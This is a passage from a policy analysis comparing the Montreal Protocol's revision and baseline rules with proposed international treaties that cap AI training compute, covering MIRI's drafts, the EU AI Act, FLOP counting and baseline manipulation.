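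The London Amendment took 25 months to enter into force and the Copenhagen Amendment took nearly 19, and even then they bound only some of the parties. By the end of July 1993, 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment. In 1997, seven years after the London meeting, the parties noted in UNEP's *Decision IX/10* that many of them had still not ratified the two amendments.

The London Amendment treats a country that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical, so members must stop trading it with that country. But the parties did not try to impose controls on new chemicals by majority vote. The 1987 text had appeared to let a two-thirds vote do this, and the London Amendment deleted that sentence. Governments were willing to be outvoted on how fast to cut a chemical, but not on whether to control it.

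The ozone treaty also has an opt-out procedure for lists of products, such as refrigerators, that contain controlled chemicals. The parties draw up a list as an annex, and each country must then ban imports of those products from non-parties unless it objects.

An AI treaty could similarly distinguish adjustments from amendments. Lowering a ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be like an adjustment because it changes a number. Extending the treaty from training models to running them, or to a new kind of AI that needs few chips, would be more like an amendment because it changes what the treaty covers. Parties could also tighten the limit without changing the ceiling by giving each operation more weight as algorithms improve.

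### A falling ceiling in the AI drafts

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a March 2023 essay in TIME magazine by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that governments put a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms become more efficient. The essay does not specify a starting figure, a rate of reduction or a body to make the decision.

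The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted later that year sets an initial ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, called the Moratorium Threshold. Developers above a lower Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, must show that they are following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. According to the draft's summary, both thresholds will need to come down as algorithms improve.

The articles themselves commit governments to less. Article III requires them to meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the Moratorium Threshold. It recognises that dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time", but it does not require the parties to lower the threshold. Under Article X, the same conference is to discuss changes to both thresholds. Neither article has a voting rule. Under Article VI, a new international agency would be responsible for adjusting the thresholds, but the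 parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. If those talks stalled, states would still meet every year to discuss the thresholds but would have no agreed procedure for changing them.

The draft also defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that reduces the computation, data, time or cost needed to build advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. The articles on revising the thresholds refer to algorithmic progress in general terms and let the conference decide how to respond. They could instead use the definition to trigger an automatic cut, for example whenever an agency measured a given improvement.

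Lowering the ceiling could also outlaw models already in use, because this draft prohibits possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold as well as developing them. If a company lawfully trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and governments then lowered the ceiling to 5 × 10^23, the company and its customers would have to stop using the model unless governments made an exception. Governments would therefore have more reason to resist each reduction. The ozone treaty mostly avoided this problem by limiting new production and consumption, so people could keep their old refrigerators after the CFC limit fell to zero.

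Among later plans, *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and others, would have an international commission oversee compute thresholds. The plans also differ in their starting limits. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, suggests a training ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the ceiling in the 2023 treaty draft. Much of today's largest-scale training could continue under that limit, which would make it easier for governments to accept. It would also leave less margin for algorithmic progress, so the rule for lowering it would matter sooner.

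### Thirty days in the MIRI draft

The 2025 draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed revision rule. Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI includes this limit because developers have already released many such models to the public, and governments cannot recall them but can prevent large modifications.

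MIRI presents all these numbers as guesses. It chose 10^24 FLOP partly because it expects models trained with that much compute and 2025 algorithms to be safe, and partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms. The monitored runs would help the treaty's technical body tell how quickly that buffer is shrinking. Its staff could examine the code and data and obtain copies of the model during training. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP began to do what had previously taken 10^24, the staff would be among the first to know. They would get new evidence from every monitored run, whereas the ozone treaty's panels report every few years.

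The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can act on that evidence by changing the thresholds immediately, without a vote, if waiting "poses a security risk". The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council decides by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China.

For example, the Director-General might lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 March because monitored runs revealed a much more efficient training method. A developer planning a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would have to wait. The lower ceiling would stay only if both governments approved it by the end of the month. Otherwise, the ceiling would return to 10^24 and the developer could begin. A large training run can take months, so an unapproved emergency cut would delay it by a fraction of that time.

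The draft does not prevent the Director-General from issuing the same change again. However, a separate clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and a Council member could argue that the veto lets it cancel an emergency cut before the thirty days end. Member countries without a Council seat would have to follow the outcome without a vote. The Council may invite some of them to join its debates, and it may admit new members later.

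The Director-General's emergency power also covers the limit on chip clusters that people may own without monitoring, which the draft sets at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. This limit has to change along with the ceiling on training compute. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, long enough to make secret violations impractical. If the ceiling fell to 10^23 FLOP, the same chips could reach it in about ten weeks.

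A related draft by the same institute, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the 10^24 ceiling and the thirty-day rule but distributes power differently. It appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The parties elect ten of the Executive Council's fifteen members, and the other five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a simple majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to lower the ceiling for the whole world, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

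That draft also makes the rules harder to loosen than to tighten. Allowing specific activities above the ceiling, such as training medical systems, requires two thirds of the Council, or ten votes. In the version with the two-member Council, the technical body can grant such exceptions unless a member vetoes them, while a permanent reduction needs both members to agree. If a government does nothing, exceptions therefore take effect and emergency cuts lapse. A treaty intended to prevent a single catastrophic training run should have the opposite defaults.

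### The European Union's adjustable threshold

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already includes a compute threshold that officials can change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if developers trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers may exceed the threshold, but they must then notify the European Commission and, unless they can rebut the presumption, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

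Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the change itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law in every member state, and no single government can block it or opt out.

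If the European institutions do nothing, the change stands, whereas under the thirty-day rule in MIRI's draft it expires. The Commission can also raise its threshold. If the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models of the day, larger training runs are a reason to raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A ceiling meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger would not rise just because developers used more compute.

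The table compares the procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | On what evidence | By what vote | How fast | Does it bind a dissenter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | All parties | Expert assessments at least every four years | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority in both groups | Eight to ten months after adoption in the 1990s | Yes |
| Ozone amendment | All parties, then each government | The same assessments | Consensus or two thirds, then ratification | 19 and 25 months for the first two major ones | No |
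| Miotti and Wasil | Yearly conference, later an agency | Progress in AI, and the agency's research | No rule in the revision articles | Review at least once a year | Unclear |
| MIRI, two-member Council | Director-General, then the Council | Monitored training runs | None for thirty days, then consensus | At once | Yes, except the United States and China |
| If Anyone Builds It, fifteen-member Council | Director-General, then the Council | Monitored training runs | None for thirty days, then a majority if consensus fails | At once | Yes |
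| EU AI Act | European Commission | Technological developments, including better algorithms | No vote needed, but Parliament or the Council can object | Three to six months after the Commission acts | Yes |

All of these procedures require someone to decide to lower the limit, so the parties to the AI treaties could leave it unchanged no matter how quickly algorithms improved.

### Speed against consent

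The ozone timetable would be too slow for limits on training compute. Even at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 80 in the four years between assessments. Yearly reviews would help, but governments would still have to propose a change, vote on it and wait for it to take effect.

Announcing a lower ceiling in advance also gives developers time to complete training runs that will soon be illegal. Chemical companies had a similar incentive to produce more before a cut, but the annual limit still applied, and customers would eventually use up whatever they stockpiled. A developer who finishes one training run, however, can use and copy the model for years. This is a good argument for letting an official lower the ceiling without warning in an emergency.

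Requiring ratification or allowing countries to opt out would also work badly for compute limits. If a few countries refused to cut CFCs, cuts elsewhere would still help protect the ozone layer, because the damage depends on total emissions. MIRI's concern is that a single dangerous system built anywhere could be disastrous. On that view, a lower ceiling that binds only the countries that agree to it gives little protection, since those most likely to refuse are those planning larger training runs. Even if the danger is less extreme, a holdout could gain an advantage over the countries that complied, which would then be tempted to follow it.

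There is a strong case for binding dissenters, as ozone adjustments do, but it is difficult to persuade powerful states to join on those terms. Countries that accepted majority decisions on ozone risked having to replace some chemicals a few years early. Under the draft with fifteen Council members, the United States or China would risk having six other governments halt its most advanced AI projects at a day's notice. Either country might refuse to sign, or might leave after losing its first important vote, and the treaty could not achieve much without it. MIRI gives the two countries a veto for roughly this reason. It adds that an agreement can respond faster when fewer parties have to approve a change.

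That is true when the two countries agree. But they also have the most to lose from a lower ceiling, and each has reason to suspect the other of proposing a cut at a convenient moment. If China's largest planned run is 9 × 10^23 FLOP and America's is 4 × 10^23, a new ceiling of 5 × 10^23 would stop only China's. A veto lets a country block such a manoeuvre, but it also lets a country ignore good evidence for a lower ceiling.

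As a compromise, an AI treaty could adapt the Montreal Protocol's original voting rule and require a two-thirds majority that also represents half of the parties' computing capacity. The largest computing powers could then block a change together, but none could do so alone unless it held more than half of the total. They would find this less alarming than one vote per country, and it would be less prone to deadlock than a pair of vetoes. The drawback is that countries would gain voting power by building more data centres, an odd incentive in a treaty meant to restrain AI.

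Changing the default might help more. Like the 50 percent CFC cut agreed in 1987, the reductions in an AI treaty could proceed on schedule unless the parties voted to stop them. States would consent once, when they joined, and no one would have to win a vote every year to keep the treaty as strict as it was at the start. An emergency cut could likewise stay in force until both the United States and China rejected it, so neither could restore the old ceiling alone.

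A reduction schedule depends on assumptions about algorithms, which could improve much faster or more slowly than expected, so the parties would still need a way to correct it. But if they disagreed, the ceiling would continue to fall, whereas under the AI treaty drafts it would stay fixed while the models trained below it became more capable.

### Government positions in 2026

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have proposed a limit on training compute that falls over time. The closest official measure is the AI Act's adjustable threshold, which does not prohibit training.

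Calls to slow AI development became more prominent that autumn, but they concerned other measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). President Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not put on the brakes.

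After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The announced terms do not include a fixed or falling limit on training compute. MIRI's draft would require both governments to agree to every lasting change to its ceiling.

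## What is counted: a national total or the largest training run

The Montreal Protocol limits the amount of ozone-depleting substances each country produces and consumes in a year. Most draft AI rules instead limit how much compute anyone may use in one training run. A percentage cut would have different effects under the two kinds of limit, because a country can stay within a national total and still train one very large model.

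### One large run or a hundred small ones

A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage to the ozone layer whichever factory made it, so governments could protect the layer by limiting the total amount released.

Training compute adds up just as easily. One run of 10^26 FLOP gives the same national total as a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP, but the largest run is a hundred times bigger in the first case. This difference matters because most of the AI drafts aim to prevent a single model from becoming too capable, and a hundred modest models are not normally equivalent to one very capable model.

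*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives an example from the development of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If OpenAI had divided that compute among a hundred models, each would have had 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and probably none could have done the arithmetic. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and underlying ability grows smoothly. On either view, a model's ability depends on the compute used to train that model, not on the total across all models.

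*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include numerical thresholds. These thresholds apply to the FLOP in a training run, the FLOP in later training of a finished model, or processing speed, and none is a yearly total for a country. Aguirre, for example, would combine a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per training run with a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at their full 16-bit speed. A developer training at that speed would reach the ceiling in about 116 days.

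A limit on total compute would be a clumsy way to prevent a large training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. MIRI's notes assume that an H100 in training works at half its rated 8-bit speed, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could perform about 5.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for about 540 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Halving the total would still leave enough for 270, and a regulator with no other tool would have to cut it by about 99.8 percent to prevent even one such run.

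### When the total still matters

Developers also use compute to learn how to train better models. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. A developer may learn from a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP how to get much more out of the next one. A ceiling on single runs does not limit the number of experiments, so it does less than a limit on the national total to slow the algorithmic progress that would eventually weaken the ceiling.

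A country's total compute also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference, or running finished models, and the rest for research and development. Twice as many chips could run about twice as many copies, so if the danger came from thousands of copies carrying out cyberattacks or doing AI research, harm would be closer to additive, as it is for CFCs. A government worried about a rival's military or economic strength also has reason to look at all of the rival's chips.

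However, a national total would restrict many companies that train no advanced models. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly two fifths of the world's AI computing capacity. National totals would also include the other three fifths.

A treaty could limit both a country's total compute and the size of its largest training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit on training runs with quotas on chip production and compute use. The limit on runs would address the risk of a single dangerous model, and the quotas would address experiments and copies.

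### The consumption formula applied to chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to tonnes of a chemical, and the Protocol's consumption formula is easy to apply to them. If a country makes 2 million chips in a year, imports 1.5 million and exports 0.5 million, its consumption is 3 million.

Chips differ in speed, so the treaty would need to weight each type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a unit much like ozone-depleting potential, with the H100 set at 1. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 because it can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI warns that rated speed is an imperfect guide to performance. Al Ramiah and colleagues say memory speed and the connections between chips also limit training, but consider them too complex to serve as the main legal trigger.

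The larger problem is that the formula measures how many chips a country adds in a year, while the amount of computation it can perform depends on all its working chips and how long it runs them. So a country that adds no chips this year can still train a model on the chips it already has.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it rose from 5 million to 15 million, the year's additions were 10 million. Suppose a treaty took those 10 million as its baseline and limited additions from 2026. The table does not account for chips wearing out.

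| Limit on yearly additions | Chips added each year | Stock at end of 2026 | Stock at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of baseline | 10 million | 25 million | 45 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 20 million | 30 million |
| 20% | 2 million | 17 million | 21 million |
| Zero | 0 | 15 million | 15 million |

A freeze, the mildest step in the ozone schedules, would let the stock triple in three years. Even an 80 percent cut would let it grow by 40 percent over the same period.

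Retirements would eventually slow this growth. If every chip lasts five years, the stock settles at five times the yearly additions, so freezing additions at 10 million a year would lead to a stock of 50 million. To hold the stock at 15 million, a treaty would have to limit additions to 3 million a year, or 30 percent of the baseline. If chips last only three years, the limit could be 5 million a year. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact figure is controversial, so governments would have to agree on a lifetime before choosing a percentage.

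The formula would also assign much of the compute to the wrong country, because AI developers can rent chips abroad, which refrigerator makers could not do with CFCs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. A developer in a country with no AI chips could train a model in a data centre abroad, and the chips would count only toward the host country's consumption.

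Errors in the accounts would also matter more. *A new production-based model for estimating emissions and banks of ODSs* (Walter-Terrinoni, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares reports on HCFC-141b, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Worldwide, imports and exports should cancel out, so consumption should equal production, but reported consumption for 1989 to 2022 was 2.7 percent higher. An error of that size makes little difference to the ozone layer. But 2.7 percent of 15 million chips is about 400,000, and if someone gathered them in one place, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at MIRI's assumed rate. MIRI therefore argues that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

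### Old chips and old refrigerators

The ozone treaty also has a gap between yearly additions and stock. It does not limit releases from chemicals already in foam, refrigerators and fire-fighting equipment. Scientists call these stores "banks". Walter-Terrinoni and colleagues write that, for most current uses, most emissions come years to decades after production.

*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (2020) found that the banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were larger than recent international assessments had suggested, and that they could account for much of the two chemicals' emissions at the time. Halons also remain a concern long after developed countries phased them out in 1994. The Protocol's technical panel was still reporting on the world's halon banks in 2026 (TEAP, 2026).

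The Protocol has succeeded despite the banks because each tonne can escape only once. After production stops, the banks shrink as they leak, which limits the remaining damage. A chip, however, can perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP each year, so after a ban on new chips, the existing stock could still be used to train models until the hardware fails.

MIRI's draft deals directly with the stock of chips. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into monitored facilities. Broken or surplus chips would still count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction. The ozone treaty similarly lets a country subtract destroyed chemicals only if it used an approved technology to destroy them.

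The draft also lets the Executive Council limit the world's yearly chip production, while allowing enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Of the draft's provisions, this one most resembles an ozone production limit. It is meant to stop a country from building up spare capacity, leaving the treaty and then training a dangerous model before others can respond. That danger depends on a country's whole capacity, so a limit on the total is well suited to it.

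### Trading allowances

If a limit applies to a total, governments can let companies trade their shares of it. The Protocol let countries transfer some production rights to each other, and carbon markets let companies trade emission permits. Trading does no environmental harm in either case, because the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide or CFC-11 doesn't depend on who produces it.

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed similar permits for compute in a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum. The views in the article are his own. His plan would cap total compute for high-stakes runs and use a risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluations, to adjust how many permits each run required. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

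Suppose the regulator sets the cap at 10^26 FLOP a year and gives a hundred developers permits for 10^24 each. If one developer buys all the others' permits, it can train a single model with 10^26 FLOP. The total hasn't changed and nobody has broken a rule, but the largest run can now be a hundred times bigger. Christoph expects the market to direct scarce compute to the "highest-value uses", and the highest bidder may well be the developer that wants to train the most powerful model.

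The multiplier would help only a little. With a multiplier of 2, the same permits would cover a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, still fifty times the original share. With a multiplier of 0.5 for strong safeguards, they would cover 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Higher prices are a sensible response to a moderate harm, because they lead companies to do less of it, but they wouldn't stop a rich developer from paying for a run that might be catastrophic.

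If each training run had a compute ceiling that no permit could override, trading would decide only who carried out the permitted runs. Trading could help limit the total number of experiments, but preventing a dangerous model would depend on the ceiling.

Christoph acknowledges several problems. The regulator would have to define a high-stakes run, stop developers from splitting their work into pieces below the threshold, and keep the monitoring system from becoming a tool for government surveillance of private companies. It might also issue too many permits, as happened at first in the European carbon market. Deciding who should hold the permits is also difficult. Five cloud and technology companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but other developers use much of it. Permits would be easier to monitor if the owners held them, but requiring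 developers to hold them would put the cost on whoever chooses the size of the run.

Trading fits the aims of *AI Cap-and-Trade* better. The paper, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, seeks to reduce energy use and help smaller companies and universities compete. Electricity use adds up across companies in the same way as emissions, so it matters little which company cuts back.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

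A ceiling on single runs avoids the problems of a national total, but inspectors still need a rule for counting. There was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The estimates omit test runs and all later training.

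Number formats are the simplest difficulty. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed, with some loss of precision. Epoch AI understands that the major AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for training. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer could switch from 16-bit to 8-bit and perform twice as many operations under the same limit.

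MIRI's draft closes this loophole by counting operations in two ways, as a plain total and as the equivalent in 16-bit operations, and using the higher result. The conversion is proportional to the number of bits, so a run of 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations converts to 7.5 × 10^23, below the draft's ceiling of 10^24. The run is still illegal because its plain total is above the ceiling. A 32-bit run of 6 × 10^23 operations would also be illegal, because it converts to 1.2 × 10^24.

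The rule protects the ceiling, but new number formats could still weaken the limit on unmonitored chips. MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumes 8-bit training. If developers learned to train well in 4-bit formats, on chips that ran them twice as fast, a cluster of the same official size could reach that total in one year.

Post-training, which is everything a developer does to improve a model after pre-training, matters more than it once did. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training the same base model to reason, took about 4 × 10^24 in total. These rounded estimates suggest that the extra training used much less compute than the original run. A count that excluded post-training would therefore omit a modest share of the compute but a larger share of the improvement.

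The EU AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data together. MIRI's draft defines a training run broadly to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and sets a separate limit on post-training. But its definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model should be added up. A developer might try ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each below the post-training limit of 10^23, for a total of 9 × 10^23. American or Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve the runs, but a rule requiring their compute to be added up would be more reliable.

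Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold laws attach no duties to this kind of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure of capability that includes both kinds:

capability score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b show how much each kind of compute contributes. If they are equal, a model trained with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by using ten times as much when it answers. If b is half of a, it needs a hundred times as much. The paper calls the formula imperfect. A treaty could not easily use it as a ceiling, because inspectors would approve a training run before anyone knew how much compute the model would later use to answer users.

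Inspectors would also have to distinguish training models from running them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. H100 chips already have counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. MIRI suggests connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run models but not train large ones with 2025 methods.

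That approach depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. MIRI judged in August 2025 that using the AI systems of the time would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. It accepts that a treaty would also have to control inference once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Models have improved since that judgement, so governments would need to recheck it before relying on a training limit alone.

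The hardest case to count is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can keep much of the stronger model's ability without repeating its training run. Suppose a developer uses DeepSeek-V3 to generate a trillion tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this requires 2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The European method would add that amount to the new model's total, but it is only about 2 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

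Regulators could instead add the stronger model's full training compute to the new model's total. That would stop developers from using distillation to get around the ceiling, but it would also penalise almost everyone, because AI-written text is now common on the internet and ends up in ordinary training data. A developer could exceed the ceiling without intending to copy anything. MIRI's draft relies more on inspection. The inspectors who approve runs above 10^22 FLOP could refuse one that depended heavily on a stronger model's outputs, but no one would check smaller runs.

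## Choosing a baseline for compute

Governments could use a baseline year for compute in two ways. They could set one worldwide ceiling on the size of a training run, equal to the largest run anyone had completed by then. Or they could freeze each country's total training compute at its level for that year, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known proposal for a freeze at the largest past run was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

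A pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" requires a way to measure power. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) says that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gives no figure. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been somewhere above that. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's exact training compute, so its competitors could only have guessed the threshold.

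The letter also quotes an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Such a limit would be looser than a freeze. If the limit on the largest run had been 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and had doubled each year, it would have reached 8 × 10^25 by 2026. The signatories endorsed the statement but asked for a complete stop.

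MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted that September that more than 30,000 people had signed the letter but the pause had not happened. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, was by then "pretty hopeful" that a British summit on AI safety would help to slow development, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He credited governments with a flurry of activity, including an American executive order on sharing safety tests and the EU AI Act, but none of these measures banned training a model larger than GPT-4.

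This is weak evidence about whether a binding freeze would hold, because any company that stopped voluntarily risked falling behind the others. It is better evidence of how quickly a baseline goes out of date. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by that December the largest data centre could have trained more than 20 models of GPT-4's size every month. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies may have trained larger models since without disclosing the compute.

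### What a year's delay is worth

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's regularly updated *Trends in AI* dashboard. Developers have used more chips at once, run them for longer and bought better ones. At the central rate, a baseline taken one year later is five times as high, and a delay of one month raises it by about 14 percent.

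World CFC use grew by only a few percent a year in the 1980s. At 5 percent a year, it would have taken 33 years to grow fivefold. At that rate, choosing 1987 instead of 1986 as the baseline year would have raised a country's baseline from 120 weighted tonnes to 126, and a slightly larger percentage cut would have offset the difference. Even HFC use, which was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, would take at least eleven years to grow fivefold at that pace.

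A later baseline year can cancel out a deep cut in training compute. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP in one year and 5 × 10^27 in the next. An 80 percent cut from the second year's level sets the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, the same as a freeze at the first year's level. A government that accepted the 80 percent cut in exchange for the later baseline would give up no more than it would have under the freeze.

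Total compute has been growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Kumar and Manning project that all the compute used to train and run AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They get this figure by averaging two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and giving the lower one three times the weight, a choice they admit is subjective.

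The growth of the largest runs may slow too. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. The leading companies have also increased their compute by using a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that once these companies use most of the chips, their growth will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers make new ones. Even if growth in the largest runs fell to 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay would raise the baseline about sixfold.

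The largest run is also an erratic measure. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model accounted for 46 percent of the year's training compute in 2020 and 15 percent in 2022. A global ceiling based on it would depend on whether one company happened to finish a record run before the cut-off date. National totals would be steadier if governments counted operations when the chips performed them rather than when the model was finished.

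### Raising the baseline on purpose

Governments that know the reference years in advance have a reason to let use rise. Developing countries had the same incentive with HCFCs and HFCs, but consumption figures do not clearly show whether any of them acted on it, because demand for refrigeration and air conditioning was rising anyway.

A country could inflate its compute baseline without adding chips by shifting existing ones to training during the reference year. Kumar and Manning assume that 40 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release, and the rest into experiments and running finished models. If a country raised the training share from 40 to 60 percent for the reference year, its baseline would rise by half. If it used every chip for training, its baseline would be 2.5 times higher, but its companies would have to stop serving customers for a year.

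A country could inflate its baseline by paying for training runs in the reference year, even if nobody used the resulting models. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. At that price, spending $100 million would add 10^26 FLOP to the country's baseline, and so to its allowance for every year of a freeze.

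A global ceiling is simpler to manipulate, because one developer could raise the limit for everyone by finishing an enormous training run just before the deadline. Its competitors would benefit from the higher limit without paying for the run, but the developer would gain the model as well as the higher limit.

One remedy is to choose a year that has already ended, as governments did when they chose 1986 for the ozone treaty, but records of past compute use can be incomplete. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data behind their forecast because the database they used was probably still missing entries for that year. Cloud companies' billing records would be more complete, but each government would gain by exaggerating its past use and would have to trust the others not to.

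Smuggled chips would make a baseline harder to set. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. MIRI thinks that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China could raise its baseline by declaring work done on these chips, but the declaration would expose its suppliers, and the United States would probably object to a larger allowance based on chips obtained by evading its export controls.

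Averaging several years protects a baseline from manipulation less than it did for chemicals. Suppose a country's training compute over three years is 1, 5 and 25 units. The average is 10.3, and four fifths of it comes from the last year, so doubling that year's use to 50 would raise the average by 81 percent. For a chemical whose use grows by 5 percent a year, doubling the last year's use would raise the average by about 35 percent. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three figures multiplied together, would be harder to manipulate because doubling any one year's use would raise it by only 26 percent.

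Governments could also set the baseline by counting each country's AI chips on a given date and assuming that every chip ran for the same number of hours. A country could not then raise its baseline by running pointless training, though it could still stockpile chips if the date lay in the future. Short notice would limit stockpiling, since developers need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre.

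### Shares between states

National baselines also lock in each country's position relative to the others. Suppose State A has ten times as much training compute as State B, but A's total triples each year while B's grows sixfold.
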